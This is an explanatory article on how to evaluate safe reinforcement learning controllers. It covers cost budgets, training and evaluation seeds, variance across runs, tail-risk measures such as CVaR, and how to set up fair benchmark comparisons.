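# Evaluating a safe reinforcement learning controller with rollouts, training curves and random seeds

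## Controllers, costs, seeds and training curves

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called a controller, by trial and error. The controller, which much of the literature calls a "policy", is a rule that takes in what a system observes and returns an action, such as a command to a robot's wheels. A training algorithm runs the controller repeatedly, usually in a simulator, and adjusts it to increase a numerical score called the reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, for unsafe behaviour, and looks for a controller that earns a high reward while keeping its cost within a set limit. Researchers aim to use such controllers in robots, autonomous vehicles and power grids, where a mistake could hurt someone or damage critical equipment.

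Practitioners evaluate a safe reinforcement learning controller by plotting reward and cost during training, repeating the training with different random seeds, counting failures in simulated episodes and watching some of those episodes. These checks show different things, and it is easy to mistake what one shows for what another shows.

### A car among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. One of them, CarGoal1, is simple enough to illustrate most of the ideas. A small car with two independently driven wheels must reach a goal area on a flat floor, and when it arrives, the simulator puts a new goal somewhere else. The reward grows as the car gets closer to the goal and includes a bonus on arrival. Circles on the floor mark hazards. The car can drive through them, but each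 time step it spends inside one adds a cost of 1.

An episode is one simulated trial, which here lasts 1,000 time steps and starts from a new random layout. A rollout is the record of the states, actions, rewards and costs at each step of an episode. The budget is the limit on an episode's total cost. Ray and colleagues set it at 25, so the car may spend, on average, 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards.

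The budget limits the average cost per episode, so a controller with a total cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half meets it exactly. Half of its episodes are still budget violations, meaning episodes whose own total exceeds 25. A failure is an event that the evaluator declared unacceptable before testing, such as a collision, and it can happen even when the controller meets its budget.

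Researchers write the whole problem as a constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, with a limit on cost added. In the form that Ray and colleagues used, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

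Here π is the controller, τ a rollout it produces, r and c the reward and cost at each time step t, and d the budget. 𝔼 is the average over all the rollouts the controller could produce. The total reward of an episode is its return. Other versions limit either the probability of a high-cost episode or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, taken as a specified share of all episodes.

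The constraint a paper defines may not exactly match the cost it reports. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark of the same kind, defines its constraint on discounted cost and requires it to hold from every starting state, but reports the undiscounted total cost, averaged over 128 test episodes.

### How training methods handle cost

The simplest approach ignores cost. PPO and TRPO, two standard training algorithms that restrain how much a single update can change the controller, optimize only the reward, so the car drives through hazards whenever that is quicker. Benchmarks include them as a reference point, because a task does not separate safe methods from unsafe ones if an unconstrained controller already stays within budget.

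A fixed-penalty method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and then trains as usual. The designer has to choose the multiple, and Ray and colleagues point out that no formula turns "at most 25 steps in hazards" into the right value. If the multiple is too small, the controller is unsafe, and if it is too large, the car may learn nothing useful. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, PPO with a fixed penalty kept its average cost under the limit on seven of eight tasks at the easiest level but on only two at the hardest.

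A Lagrangian method lets the penalty adjust itself. It multiplies the cost by a weight λ and, as training proceeds, updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big),$$

where C is the average episode cost just measured and η a step size. If the car averages 40 against a budget of 25, the weight goes up and hazards become more expensive; below 25 it comes down again. The designer states the budget and no longer has to guess the penalty. The weight reacts only after the cost has moved, though, so the cost can overshoot on the way.

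Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the limit into each update. Each update solves a small optimisation problem to find the controller with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current one and whose predicted cost is within budget. CPO recalculates the penalty every time instead of carrying a weight over from the previous update. Its weakness is that it relies on these predictions. Ray and colleagues, who included Achiam, tested it on the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks and found that, on average, it exceeded the budget by 59% of the amount that unconstrained PPO did, compared with 2 to 3% for the two Lagrangian methods. They attributed this to approximation errors and noted that it contradicted the 2017 result.

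A filter works on the controller's actions. When the controller proposes a wheel command, the filter predicts whether it would lead somewhere unsafe and, if so, substitutes another, such as the nearest command it predicts to be safe. In some early work, a human overrode the controller instead. Which command is nearest depends on how the designer scales the commands, and Ray and colleagues caution that such methods can be sensitive to that choice. An evaluator also has to be clear whether the test covers the controller with its filter or the controller alone, because the two may behave quite differently.

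OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of an open-source library, gives figures for a later version of the car task, after 10 million training steps with a budget of 25:

| Training method | Treatment of cost | Reward | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignored | 33.4 ± 2.9 | 58.1 ± 42.1 |
| TRPO | ignored | 36.6 ± 0.2 | 55.6 ± 12.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjustable penalty | 13.3 ± 9.3 | 21.7 ± 32.1 |
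| TRPO-Lagrangian | adjustable penalty | 27.0 ± 1.8 | 26.8 ± 5.6 |
| CPO | constrained update | 25.5 ± 2.7 | 43.3 ± 14.4 |

PPO-Lagrangian is the only method in this group with an average cost under 25, but its spread is larger than its average. If the ± figure is a standard deviation, as it is in the page's other table, at least one of the measurements behind the 21.7 average must have been more than twice the budget, because costs cannot be negative. The two Lagrangian rows also differ by a factor of two in reward, so a verdict on "the Lagrangian method" depends heavily on the underlying algorithm.

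### Where the randomness comes from

A training run is one complete training of one method. Its training seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, including the initial weights of the controller's neural network and the algorithm's exploratory actions. Each training seed yields a different controller.

*GzDRL* (2026), which describes a training system built on the Gazebo robot simulator, isolates the effect of the training seed. It reports ten training runs of a hovering controller, five with the same training seed and five with different ones. The environment seed and everything else were held fixed, and every saved controller was tested on the same 20 episodes. The curves from the five runs with the same seed coincided, while those from the other five spread widely.

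Randomness later in training may affect a run's score more than its starting weights do. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) tested this on simulated robot tasks, using pairs of runs with the same initial network and the same first batch of experience but different randomness afterwards. The correlation between scores within a pair fluctuated around zero, though this is a noisy estimate from ten runs. Hardware can also add randomness. OmniSafe advises users to train on CPUs rather than GPUs if they want to match its published results closely.

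An evaluation seed instead fixes the starting layout and disturbances of a test episode. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) lists the two kinds of seed separately, unlike many papers. Its driving experiments used three training seeds on the easy task, five on the medium and ten on the hard, and tested each controller on 50 episodes with evaluation seeds 10000 to 10049. But a new seed number does not guarantee a new situation. These evaluation seeds drew on the same pool of scenarios as training, as the paper acknowledges. In a second simulator, the seeds did not reproduce the starting states.

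Many controllers assign a probability to each action and draw one at random. During training, these draws provide the exploration. At test time, the evaluator can keep drawing actions or have the controller always take the action at the center of its distribution, as the driving experiments did. The evaluator should report which method was used, because the two can produce different costs from the same layout.

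In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Chan, Fishman and colleagues separately measure variation over time within a run, between runs, and between rollouts of one finished controller. The algorithms with the best median performance in their tests were not always the most reliable.

### Five seeds, 100 episodes each

Suppose a team trains the car with five training seeds and tests each resulting controller on 100 episodes. The team has 500 rollouts but only five controllers, and how well the results support a claim about the method depends mostly on the number of controllers.

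The appendix to *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* derives the reason for rewards, and the same algebra holds for costs. Assume that training runs are independent and that, for a given controller, so are its episodes. The variance of the overall average is then the variance of one controller's average divided by the number of runs, R. One controller's average misses the method's true mean for two reasons: this controller is better or worse than the typical one, and S episodes measure it imperfectly. The errors from the episodes average to zero for any given controller, so the cross term between the two drops out, leaving

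$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{R\,S}.$$

Suppose the controllers' true average costs have a standard deviation of 10, and the costs of any one controller's episodes have a standard deviation of 30. With five seeds and 100 episodes each, the variance of the overall average is 100/5 + 900/500 = 21.8, so the standard error (the typical size of the error in the average) is about 4.7. A team that treated the rollouts as 500 independent tests of the method would compute 1.4, less than a third of the correct figure. Increasing the number of episodes from 100 to 10,000 per controller reduces the standard error only to 4.5. Spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 training seeds, with 25 episodes each, reduces it to 2.6 but requires 15 more training runs.

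Pooling also hides differences between controllers. If four of the five controllers never collide and the fifth collides in half its episodes, the pooled failure rate is 10%, even though no controller fails at that rate.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a good example of how to report results across seeds. Its experiments used ten training seeds and 1,000 test episodes per controller. It calculates confidence intervals from ten summaries, one per seed, rather than treating the 10,000 episodes as separate samples. It also reports the share of safe episodes for the worst seed.

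### From cost curves to a common protocol

Early papers had no shared way of comparing methods on safety. According to Ray and colleagues, Achiam's group in 2017 and Chow's in 2018 and 2019 compared training curves for cost and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes over the limit. The groups of Saunders, Pham and Dalal counted how many times the system entered an undesired state during training. Counting is less subjective than judging a curve by eye, but longer runs naturally produce higher counts.

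Ray and colleagues proposed three measures for each training run: the average return of the final controller, its average episode cost compared with the budget, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of time steps. The cost rate covers the system's behavior while learning, including its mistakes, but not separate test episodes. They ranked any controller over budget below every controller within it. Of two controllers that meet the budget after equally long training, one ranks higher if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. To combine tasks, they divided each score by that of unconstrained PPO and averaged the results. They used three training seeds per task.

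Benchmarks today mostly use between three and ten random seeds. FSRL's *Benchmarks*, the results page of another software library, averages its curves over three. OmniSafe uses five, as does *SB-TRPO* (2025), whose comparison sets the cost budget at zero. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on training from recorded data, uses three seeds, with a repeat on six as a check. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten after finding that adding seeds beyond five narrowed their uncertainty only slowly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), on a type of action filter, also uses ten, and it plots a running total of safety violations, which is an older practice.

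*SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, notes that there is no standard number of training runs. It recommends at least five, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Of the 66 papers it covers, 38 do not discuss repeated training runs.

### Three claims

"The Lagrangian method keeps the car safe" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim may be that a training method will tend to produce a better controller than a rival method when run with an untried training seed. The relevant evidence is the final reward and cost of several runs per method, with one result per run, together with their training curves. The cost rate is also relevant, especially when training takes place on real equipment. Another thousand test episodes with a single controller would add almost no evidence.

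Someone about to use one particular controller, say the file saved at the end of the run with training seed 3, wants to know whether that controller rarely fails in the simulator. The other four controllers matter little for this question. The evidence is a large number of test episodes with new evaluation seeds, and 500 episodes are 500 independent tests if the simulator draws each layout afresh. Watching rollouts helps to show how the controller fails and whether the cost leaves out something dangerous. The training curve is weak evidence because the algorithm was still changing the controller while the curve was being recorded. In the car runs of Ray and colleagues, it did so after every 30 episodes' worth of experience.

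Simulated episodes support the claim that a real car will be safe only as far as the simulator resembles the world in the respects that matter. Ray and colleagues say their environments are inspired by practical robotics problems but do not simulate them exactly. They also expect that for many problems no simulator will be accurate enough. Running more training seeds or simulated episodes cannot settle whether the car's tyres slip on a wet floor or a sensor misses a glass door. To find out, somebody has to take measurements on the physical car and compare them with the simulator's predictions.

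## Choosing what counts as unsafe

An evaluator should choose the safety measure before the first training run. Different measures can rank the same controllers differently, so an evaluator who chooses after seeing the results can often find one that favors a preferred method.

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) tested a more cautious way of updating controllers, partly on simulated legged robots that incur a cost when they fall. To show that this method reduced the highest episode costs, the paper reported the 95th percentile for a robot called Ant but the 80th for one called Walker2d. A footnote explains that Walker2d's 95th percentile had stayed near 1. The disclosure helps, but using the lower percentile can hide falls. If a fall ends the episode, so each episode costs 0 or 1, the 80th percentile is 0 for any controller that falls in fewer than 20% of episodes.

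Thresholds need the same care. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored robot arms that follow written instructions against limits on contact force, tilting and other hazards. The limits came from safety standards, hardware ratings and earlier benchmarks, not from the behavior of the controllers under test. The paper then re-scored the same episodes with limits between half and 2.5 times the originals, and the top controller changed in 18 of the 57 rankings where any score changed.

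### Four measures over a set of episodes

Let C₁ to Cₙ be the total costs of n test episodes and d the budget. Let fᵢ be 1 if the declared failure happened in episode i and 0 otherwise. The three simplest measures are

$$\text{mean cost}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}C_i,\qquad \text{share over budget}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[C_i>d],\qquad \text{failure share}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i ,$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. CVaR, the average cost of the worst share α of episodes, is

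$$\operatorname{CVaR}_{\alpha}=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}q(u)\,du .$$

Here q(u) is the cost at quantile u, so q(0.9) is the 90th percentile. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, the estimate is the average of the ten highest costs.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a cost budget of 25. A controller has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within budget, but the mean over its worst tenth of episodes is 100. The table lists it as controller A alongside two other invented controllers, and counts any unsafe step as a failure.

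| Controller | Mean cost | Over budget | Failure share | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90 episodes at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| B: 100 episodes at 20 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| C: 70 episodes at 0, 30 at 30 | 9 | 30% | 30% | 30 |

All three meet the average budget, but each of the four measures ranks them in a different order. C ranks first on the mean because a few terrible episodes can produce the same average as many mildly bad ones. B ranks first on the share of episodes over budget, which counts an episode costing 26 the same as one costing 1,000. A ranks first on the failure share, which counts a brush against an obstacle the same as a crash unless the evaluator defined failure more narrowly. The failure share also omits any harm not listed as a failure.

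CVaR reflects how costly the bad episodes are, but it can still stay within the budget when there is a rare disaster. Suppose that in 1,000 episodes one costs 1,000, the next 99 cost 5 each and the rest cost nothing. The worst tenth of episodes then has an average cost of about 15, which is within the budget.

The share α also has to be fixed in advance. Controller A's CVaR is 100 for the worst 10% of episodes, 40 for the worst 25% and 20 for the worst half, so it passes the last test and fails the other two. Software can also introduce an error by using a simpler definition of CVaR, which averages all costs at or above the cutoff. For the worst half of A's episodes the cutoff is 0, so every episode is included and the result is 10 instead of 20.

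Because costs cannot be negative, CVaR is never more than the mean divided by α. The worst tenth of episodes can therefore average at most ten times the mean, and controller A reaches this limit. A ratio close to ten means that nearly all the cost came from a tenth of the episodes.

### Depth and duration

In Safety Gym's standard tasks, an episode's total cost is the number of unsafe steps. It does not reflect how hard the robot hit something or whether the unsafe steps were clustered together.

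Fan and colleagues measure the depth of the worst violation. They point out that a simple pass or fail treats a contact of 201 newtons against a limit of 200 the same as an impact of 500. For a rule with an upper limit L and a severe level S, their score for a measured peak x is

$$\text{depth}=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,x-L)}{S-L}\right).$$

The severe level for contact force is 400 newtons, so a force of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and a force of 500 newtons scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation of any rule, or 0 if it is safe, and the controller's score is the average over all episodes.

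Depth and frequency can rank controllers differently. On the benchmark's kitchen tasks, a controller called π₀ had the fewest episodes that were successful but unsafe, yet its average depth score of 0.318 was the worst of nine. The score is also capped at 1, so a force of 5,000 newtons counts the same as one of 400. Pushing a bystander object 10 millimeters also scores 1, but Fan and colleagues warn against reading equal scores under different rules as equal harm.

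Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, measure duration instead. They compare two paths around a forbidden zone with similar total costs. One stays inside for eight consecutive steps, while the other dips in and out and never stays longer than three. Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), separates the two:

$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\right].$$

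D is a batch of episodes collected between updates of the controller, m is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, and l is the episode's length. The measure is the highest m/l in each batch, averaged over batches. Eckel and colleagues apply it to each third of training separately and usually keep only the worst 10% of batches. An evaluator could apply the same formula to test episodes from a finished controller.

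EMCC does not measure the depth of violations or how often they recur. A car that crosses twenty hazards for three steps each scores the same as a car that crosses one hazard for three steps, if their episodes are equally long. In three of the forbidden-zone tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the zone. Its average cost was 9 or slightly more, above the limit of 5. But because the crossing took only about nine of the 50 steps, its EMCC late in training was about 0.2, the lowest or nearly the lowest of five methods. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC beside the cost curve.

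Batch size affects the result too. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch in these experiments, while the other three methods collected one. The maximum of ten ratios tends to be higher than a single ratio, so the comparison penalizes the methods with larger batches. Using the same number of episodes per batch for every method would remove this problem.

Whether the depth or duration of a violation matters more depends on the harm. Fan and colleagues found that the longest period above a force limit was typically one control step on tabletop tasks and four in kitchens, or 200 milliseconds at most. Tilted and displaced objects typically stayed that way for dozens of steps. A measure of consecutive steps would give a hard impact a low score, while a measure of depth would give a cup held at a spilling angle the same score after one second as after ten.

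### Costs in the worst tenth of episodes

In an October 2026 preprint, Tetteh and Fleming measured CVaR for five common training methods on three navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They did not test every method on every task. One method, SAC-Lagrangian, adds an adjustable cost penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns repeatedly from stored experience. Another, FOCOPS, solves a constrained problem at each update, as CPO does, but with simpler calculations.

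PointGoal1 is similar to the car task, but its robot is easier to steer. PointGoal2 has more obstacles, and in PointButton1 the robot must press the right buttons while avoiding hazards. Each final controller drove for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps with a budget of 25. The table shows results averaged over training runs.

| Task | Method | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR ÷ budget |
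|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
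| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

In every row, the cost for the worst tenth is at least 4.4 times the budget. The highest figure comes from a single run, but three runs of the same method reported later in the paper have a slightly higher average of 475.

The paper's title describes only one of these rows, CPO on PointGoal1, which is within the average budget. The other eight exceed it, so a table of mean costs would have been enough to identify them. A later test on PointPush1, in which the robot pushes a box, provides stronger examples. SAC-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 8 there, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 76. A second method averaged 20 and its worst tenth averaged 204, so nearly all of its cost came from that tenth.

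The short training runs are another reason for caution. They lasted one million steps, a tenth of the length OmniSafe used for the car results. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO discard their experience after each update, so they might have done better with longer training.

### Tightening the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the worst episodes within budget, using four kinds of stricter training:

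- A learned predictor estimated whether a violation lay ahead, and in some versions the controller pursued reward only where the predictor found the state safe.
- The controller observed how much of its budget remained and received a penalty in place of reward once it had overspent.
- A Lagrangian method set its penalty weight from the worst of the ten latest training episodes, or from their average plus a multiple of their spread.
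- A learned model predicted a range of possible future costs for each action, and training penalized the upper end of that range.

None of the methods worked. On PointGoal1, stronger penalties pushed the return toward zero, while the cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. In nine runs on PointButton1, the return stayed near zero and the cost of the worst tenth was between 200 and 420. The archive holds 38 runs across the two tasks, each with a different configuration and a single training seed, so it provides little evidence of how much any one configuration varies. Still, the failure was consistent across quite different methods.

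Results were much better in locomotion, where a legged robot runs forward and each step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1. For these tests, Tetteh and Fleming added OQ-SAC, a version of SAC that penalizes the high end of predicted costs and tries promising actions more readily during training. The table shows return, then CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes. Both are averaged over three training seeds, except for OQ-SAC on Walker2d, which used five.

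| Robot | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |

A method counted as safe only if every seed's controller passed. OQ-SAC passed on three robots and narrowly failed on Walker2d, where one of five controllers had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian passed on Ant and Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian passed on none. Its averages for Hopper and Ant are below the budget of 25, but at least one controller for each of those robots exceeded it.

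OQ-SAC's special features were not essential on HalfCheetah and Hopper. A version that penalized the average predicted cost rather than the high end of the predictions also passed on every seed for both robots. SAC-Lagrangian passed on both too, with one seed each, when trained with an average-cost target of 10 or 5 instead of 25. A limit on average cost can therefore control the worst episodes on some tasks if the designer sets it low enough.

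Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when a controller can regularly produce episodes that are both safe and productive. In a further test of 200 episodes per controller, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with typical returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2 its safe episodes earned almost nothing, and on PointButton1 only 7% of episodes were both safe and high-return. A legged robot can obey a speed limit by running a little slower, but hazards may lie between a navigating robot and its goal, which Tetteh and Fleming offer as one possible explanation.

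The experiments cannot confirm it, because at least one method succeeded on every locomotion task and none succeeded on any navigation task. One experiment, with a single training seed, varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. As the hazards increased from one to four to eight, the return stayed near 27, while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. The cost exceeded the budget even with one hazard. Each CVaR estimate is also based on only ten episodes, and the study covers one type of cost and no camera images.

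### Low cost from doing little or stopping early

A controller can reduce its cost by hardly attempting the task. On PointGoal1, CPO had the lowest mean cost (19), but its return was 2.9, while three other methods had returns of about 25. CPO would still rank first under Ray and colleagues' rule, because it was the only method whose average cost was within the budget.

CPO made little progress on the task, but its worst episodes were still unsafe. Their cost averaged 139, more than in the worst episodes of SAC-Lagrangian or TRPO-Lagrangian, which did far more of the task. This may be because a robot that lingers inside a hazard adds cost at every step, but Tetteh and Fleming did not report how the CPO controllers moved, so this is a guess.

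The test with two hazards had a similar result. The controller stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, the highest share for any number of hazards, but its return was −0.4. Its worst ten episodes averaged 116, so the six over budget must have averaged at least 177.

A useless controller can also score well on CVaR. WCSAC, a version of SAC designed to limit the worst costs, passed the test on Ant with all three seeds and a CVaR of 4.5, but its return was −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC. A table listing only costs would make the two look about equally good.

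Even a measure that includes success can mislead. Fan and colleagues report the share of all episodes that are successful but unsafe. A robot can lower this share by failing more often. On the kitchen tasks, the share was 12% for π₀ and 38% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, but π₀ completed only 32% of its tasks, compared with 82% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Among successful episodes, the difference was much smaller, with 38% unsafe for π₀ and 46% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

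Ending an episode early also reduces its total cost. Suppose one robot runs for 1,000 steps and breaks the speed limit in 40 of them, while another breaks it in 20 steps and falls over at step 100. Only the second robot stays within a budget of 25 such steps per episode, although it speeds five times as often.

Eckel and colleagues found a related effect with Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episodes can end early. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episode costs than SAC-LB, another variant of SAC, but its episodes were much shorter. Its longest unsafe stretches took up a larger share of each episode, with an EMCC of 0.85 against 0.76. Eckel and colleagues concluded that SAC-LB explored more safely in that period. The evidence is weak, because TRPO-Lagrangian's figure is the maximum of ten episodes per batch and SAC-LB's comes from one. Over all of training, TRPO-Lagrangian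 had a much lower cost per step, 0.17 against 0.73.

Evaluators should report return or task success, average episode length and cost per step in the same table as total cost. If a fall is itself harmful, they should count it as a failure, as Mani and colleagues did, so that a controller does not benefit from ending an episode by falling.

### A limit on the average or on every episode

Most methods in this field limit the expected, or average, cost. Ray and colleagues argued for constraints in 2019. Engineers already make systems safe by keeping them away from hazardous conditions. A safety requirement also usually has a level below which reducing the cost further brings no useful benefit, and a constraint expresses that level directly. A rule such as "do not strike a person" can carry over from one task to another, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling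 the next.

Much of this argument supports constraints in general, including the alternatives that Ray and colleagues mentioned, such as a separate limit for each state. They chose expected total cost for their benchmark and justified adding up costs over training because "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk." That is reasonable for harms that accumulate, such as wear on a motor or energy drawn from a battery. Expected cost is also convenient, since it has the same mathematical form as expected return and standard algorithms can optimize it.

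Critics argue that many physical harms do not add up in this way. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call limits on every state necessary for tasks such as autonomous driving and robot manipulation. Researchers have written stricter requirements in several forms, including

$$c_t\le w\ \text{ at every step},\qquad P\Big(\sum_t c_t\le d\Big)=1,\qquad P(s_t\in S\ \text{for all } t)\ge 1-\delta .$$

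The first constraint caps the cost of each step at w. The second requires practically every episode to stay within the budget, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a discounted version of it. The third, from *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), requires the system to stay inside a safe set of states S for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

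*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that safety averaged over time is necessary but not sufficient for a high probability of staying safe through a whole episode. If a robot stays in the safe set throughout 99% of its episodes, then at any given step it is safe at least 99% of the time. But a robot that makes exactly one unsafe move in every 1,000-step episode is safe 99.9% of the time and never completes a safe episode.

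A low enough limit on mean cost also limits the share of episodes with any unsafe step. If each unsafe step costs 1, every such episode costs at least 1, so their share cannot exceed the mean cost. To keep that share to at most 1%, the designer can require a mean cost of at most 0.01, which is 2,500 times stricter than a budget of 25. However, a controller can meet the 1% limit with a higher mean cost. For example, one that spends 100 steps in hazards in 1% of its episodes, and none in the rest, has a mean cost of 1.

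A controller may be unable to meet strict limits and still do the task. One of the methods that failed in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests adds the remaining budget to the controller's observations. It came from work that aimed to keep every episode within budget. A random layout may also leave no safe route to the goal. When Fan and colleagues tested controllers on moving an object from a drawer to a counter in a kitchen, every successful episode by every controller broke a safety rule. In such a case, the evaluator should decide whether the task requires the contact that broke the rule or the limit is wrong before comparing controllers.

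For the car, the choice depends on what the circles on the floor represent. If they are rough ground that wears down the tires, an average of 25 steps inside them per episode is a sensible limit. If they mark places where people are standing, the same limit would allow the car to drive into someone in every episode.

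## Setting up a fair comparison

Besides the safety measure, the evaluator chooses the rival methods, the amount of training and tuning, the seeds, which saved controller to test and what to do with runs that crash. Each choice can favor one method enough to decide which wins, often without anyone intending it, so the evaluator should write them all down before the comparison starts.

### The claim and the methods

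The claim "Lagrangian training is safer" is too vague to test. A testable version for the car would specify the methods, the amount of training, the controllers and the measures, as in "After 10 million training steps, TRPO-Lagrangian's final controllers earn a higher average return than CPO's, and their average cost over all training seeds is at most 25."

The claim also needs a margin around the budget. A Lagrangian method pushes its average cost toward the budget from both sides, so the measured average often lands slightly above or below it by chance. In their CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues call a method safe if its average cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins the task. On the easiest version of Point Goal, where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 but lost to PPO-Lagrangian, which earned 34.3, because FOCOPS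 had an average cost of 25.1 and PPO-Lagrangian had 24.9.

Baselines should differ from the new method in as few ways as possible. Most of the seven safe methods in this benchmark build on PPO, so differences between them come mainly from how they handle cost. But in OmniSafe's car results, replacing PPO with TRPO under the same kind of penalty doubled the reward. A team that proposes a new penalty for TRPO should therefore compare it with TRPO-Lagrangian, because an improvement over PPO-Lagrangian might come from TRPO alone.

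### Reference controllers

A comparison needs an unconstrained method as a reference point, because that method may stay within the cost limit anyway. Tomilin and colleagues test eight CRAX tasks at three difficulty levels, with a cost limit of 25. At the easiest level, unconstrained PPO finished with an average cost of 20.2 on Humanoid Height, where a humanoid robot moves forward under a low ceiling, and 15.0 on Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot steps around hazard zones. PPO also had the best result on Humanoid Height. Meeting the limit on these two tasks at this level therefore doesn't distinguish a constrained method from an unconstrained one.

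Differences in reward on such a task may be caused by something other than the limit. A Lagrangian weight that starts at zero should stay there while the measured cost is under budget, so PPO-Lagrangian should train much as PPO does. Yet it earned a reward of 2,793 on Humanoid Height, compared with 5,230 for PPO. One possible reason is that the software compares the cost per step with the budget divided by the full episode length. A short episode could then raise the weight even if its total cost was below the budget of 25.

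The unconstrained method also has to be well trained. Removing a limit cannot lower the best achievable reward, because every controller that meets the limit is still allowed. But on the middle level of Point Goal, the reward was 30.0 for unconstrained PPO and 73.3 for constrained FOCOPS. PPO's reward was far below what was possible, so it is not a useful upper bound there.

A controller that sends a zero command at every step needs no training and shows what a method can score without attempting the task. In the hardest version of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the floor. P3O, a method that increases its cost penalty while the controller is over budget, won with a reward of 0.1 at a cost of 1.4, while PPO earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9. Tomilin and colleagues did not test a do-nothing controller, so it is unclear whether P3O did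 better than standing still.

The evaluator should also test a conventional controller where one exists. For the car, an engineer could write a rule that steers toward the goal and turns away from nearby hazards. If this rule achieved a return of 25 at a cost of 5, a learned controller with the same return and a cost of 20 would be a poor choice, even if it met the cost limit. A conventional controller can also show that the task is possible within the limit, which is in doubt for the hardest version of Spider Lift.

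### Equal training and equal tuning

Tomilin and colleagues trained every method for 500 million steps, but methods can require different amounts of computation for the same number of steps. In their tests, SAC used each stored step about 16 times, and a full SAC run on one task took 41 minutes, compared with 13 for PPO. If the claim is about learning on a physical robot, where every step takes time and may cause damage, the evaluator should give each method the same number of steps. In a fast simulator, computing time may matter more.

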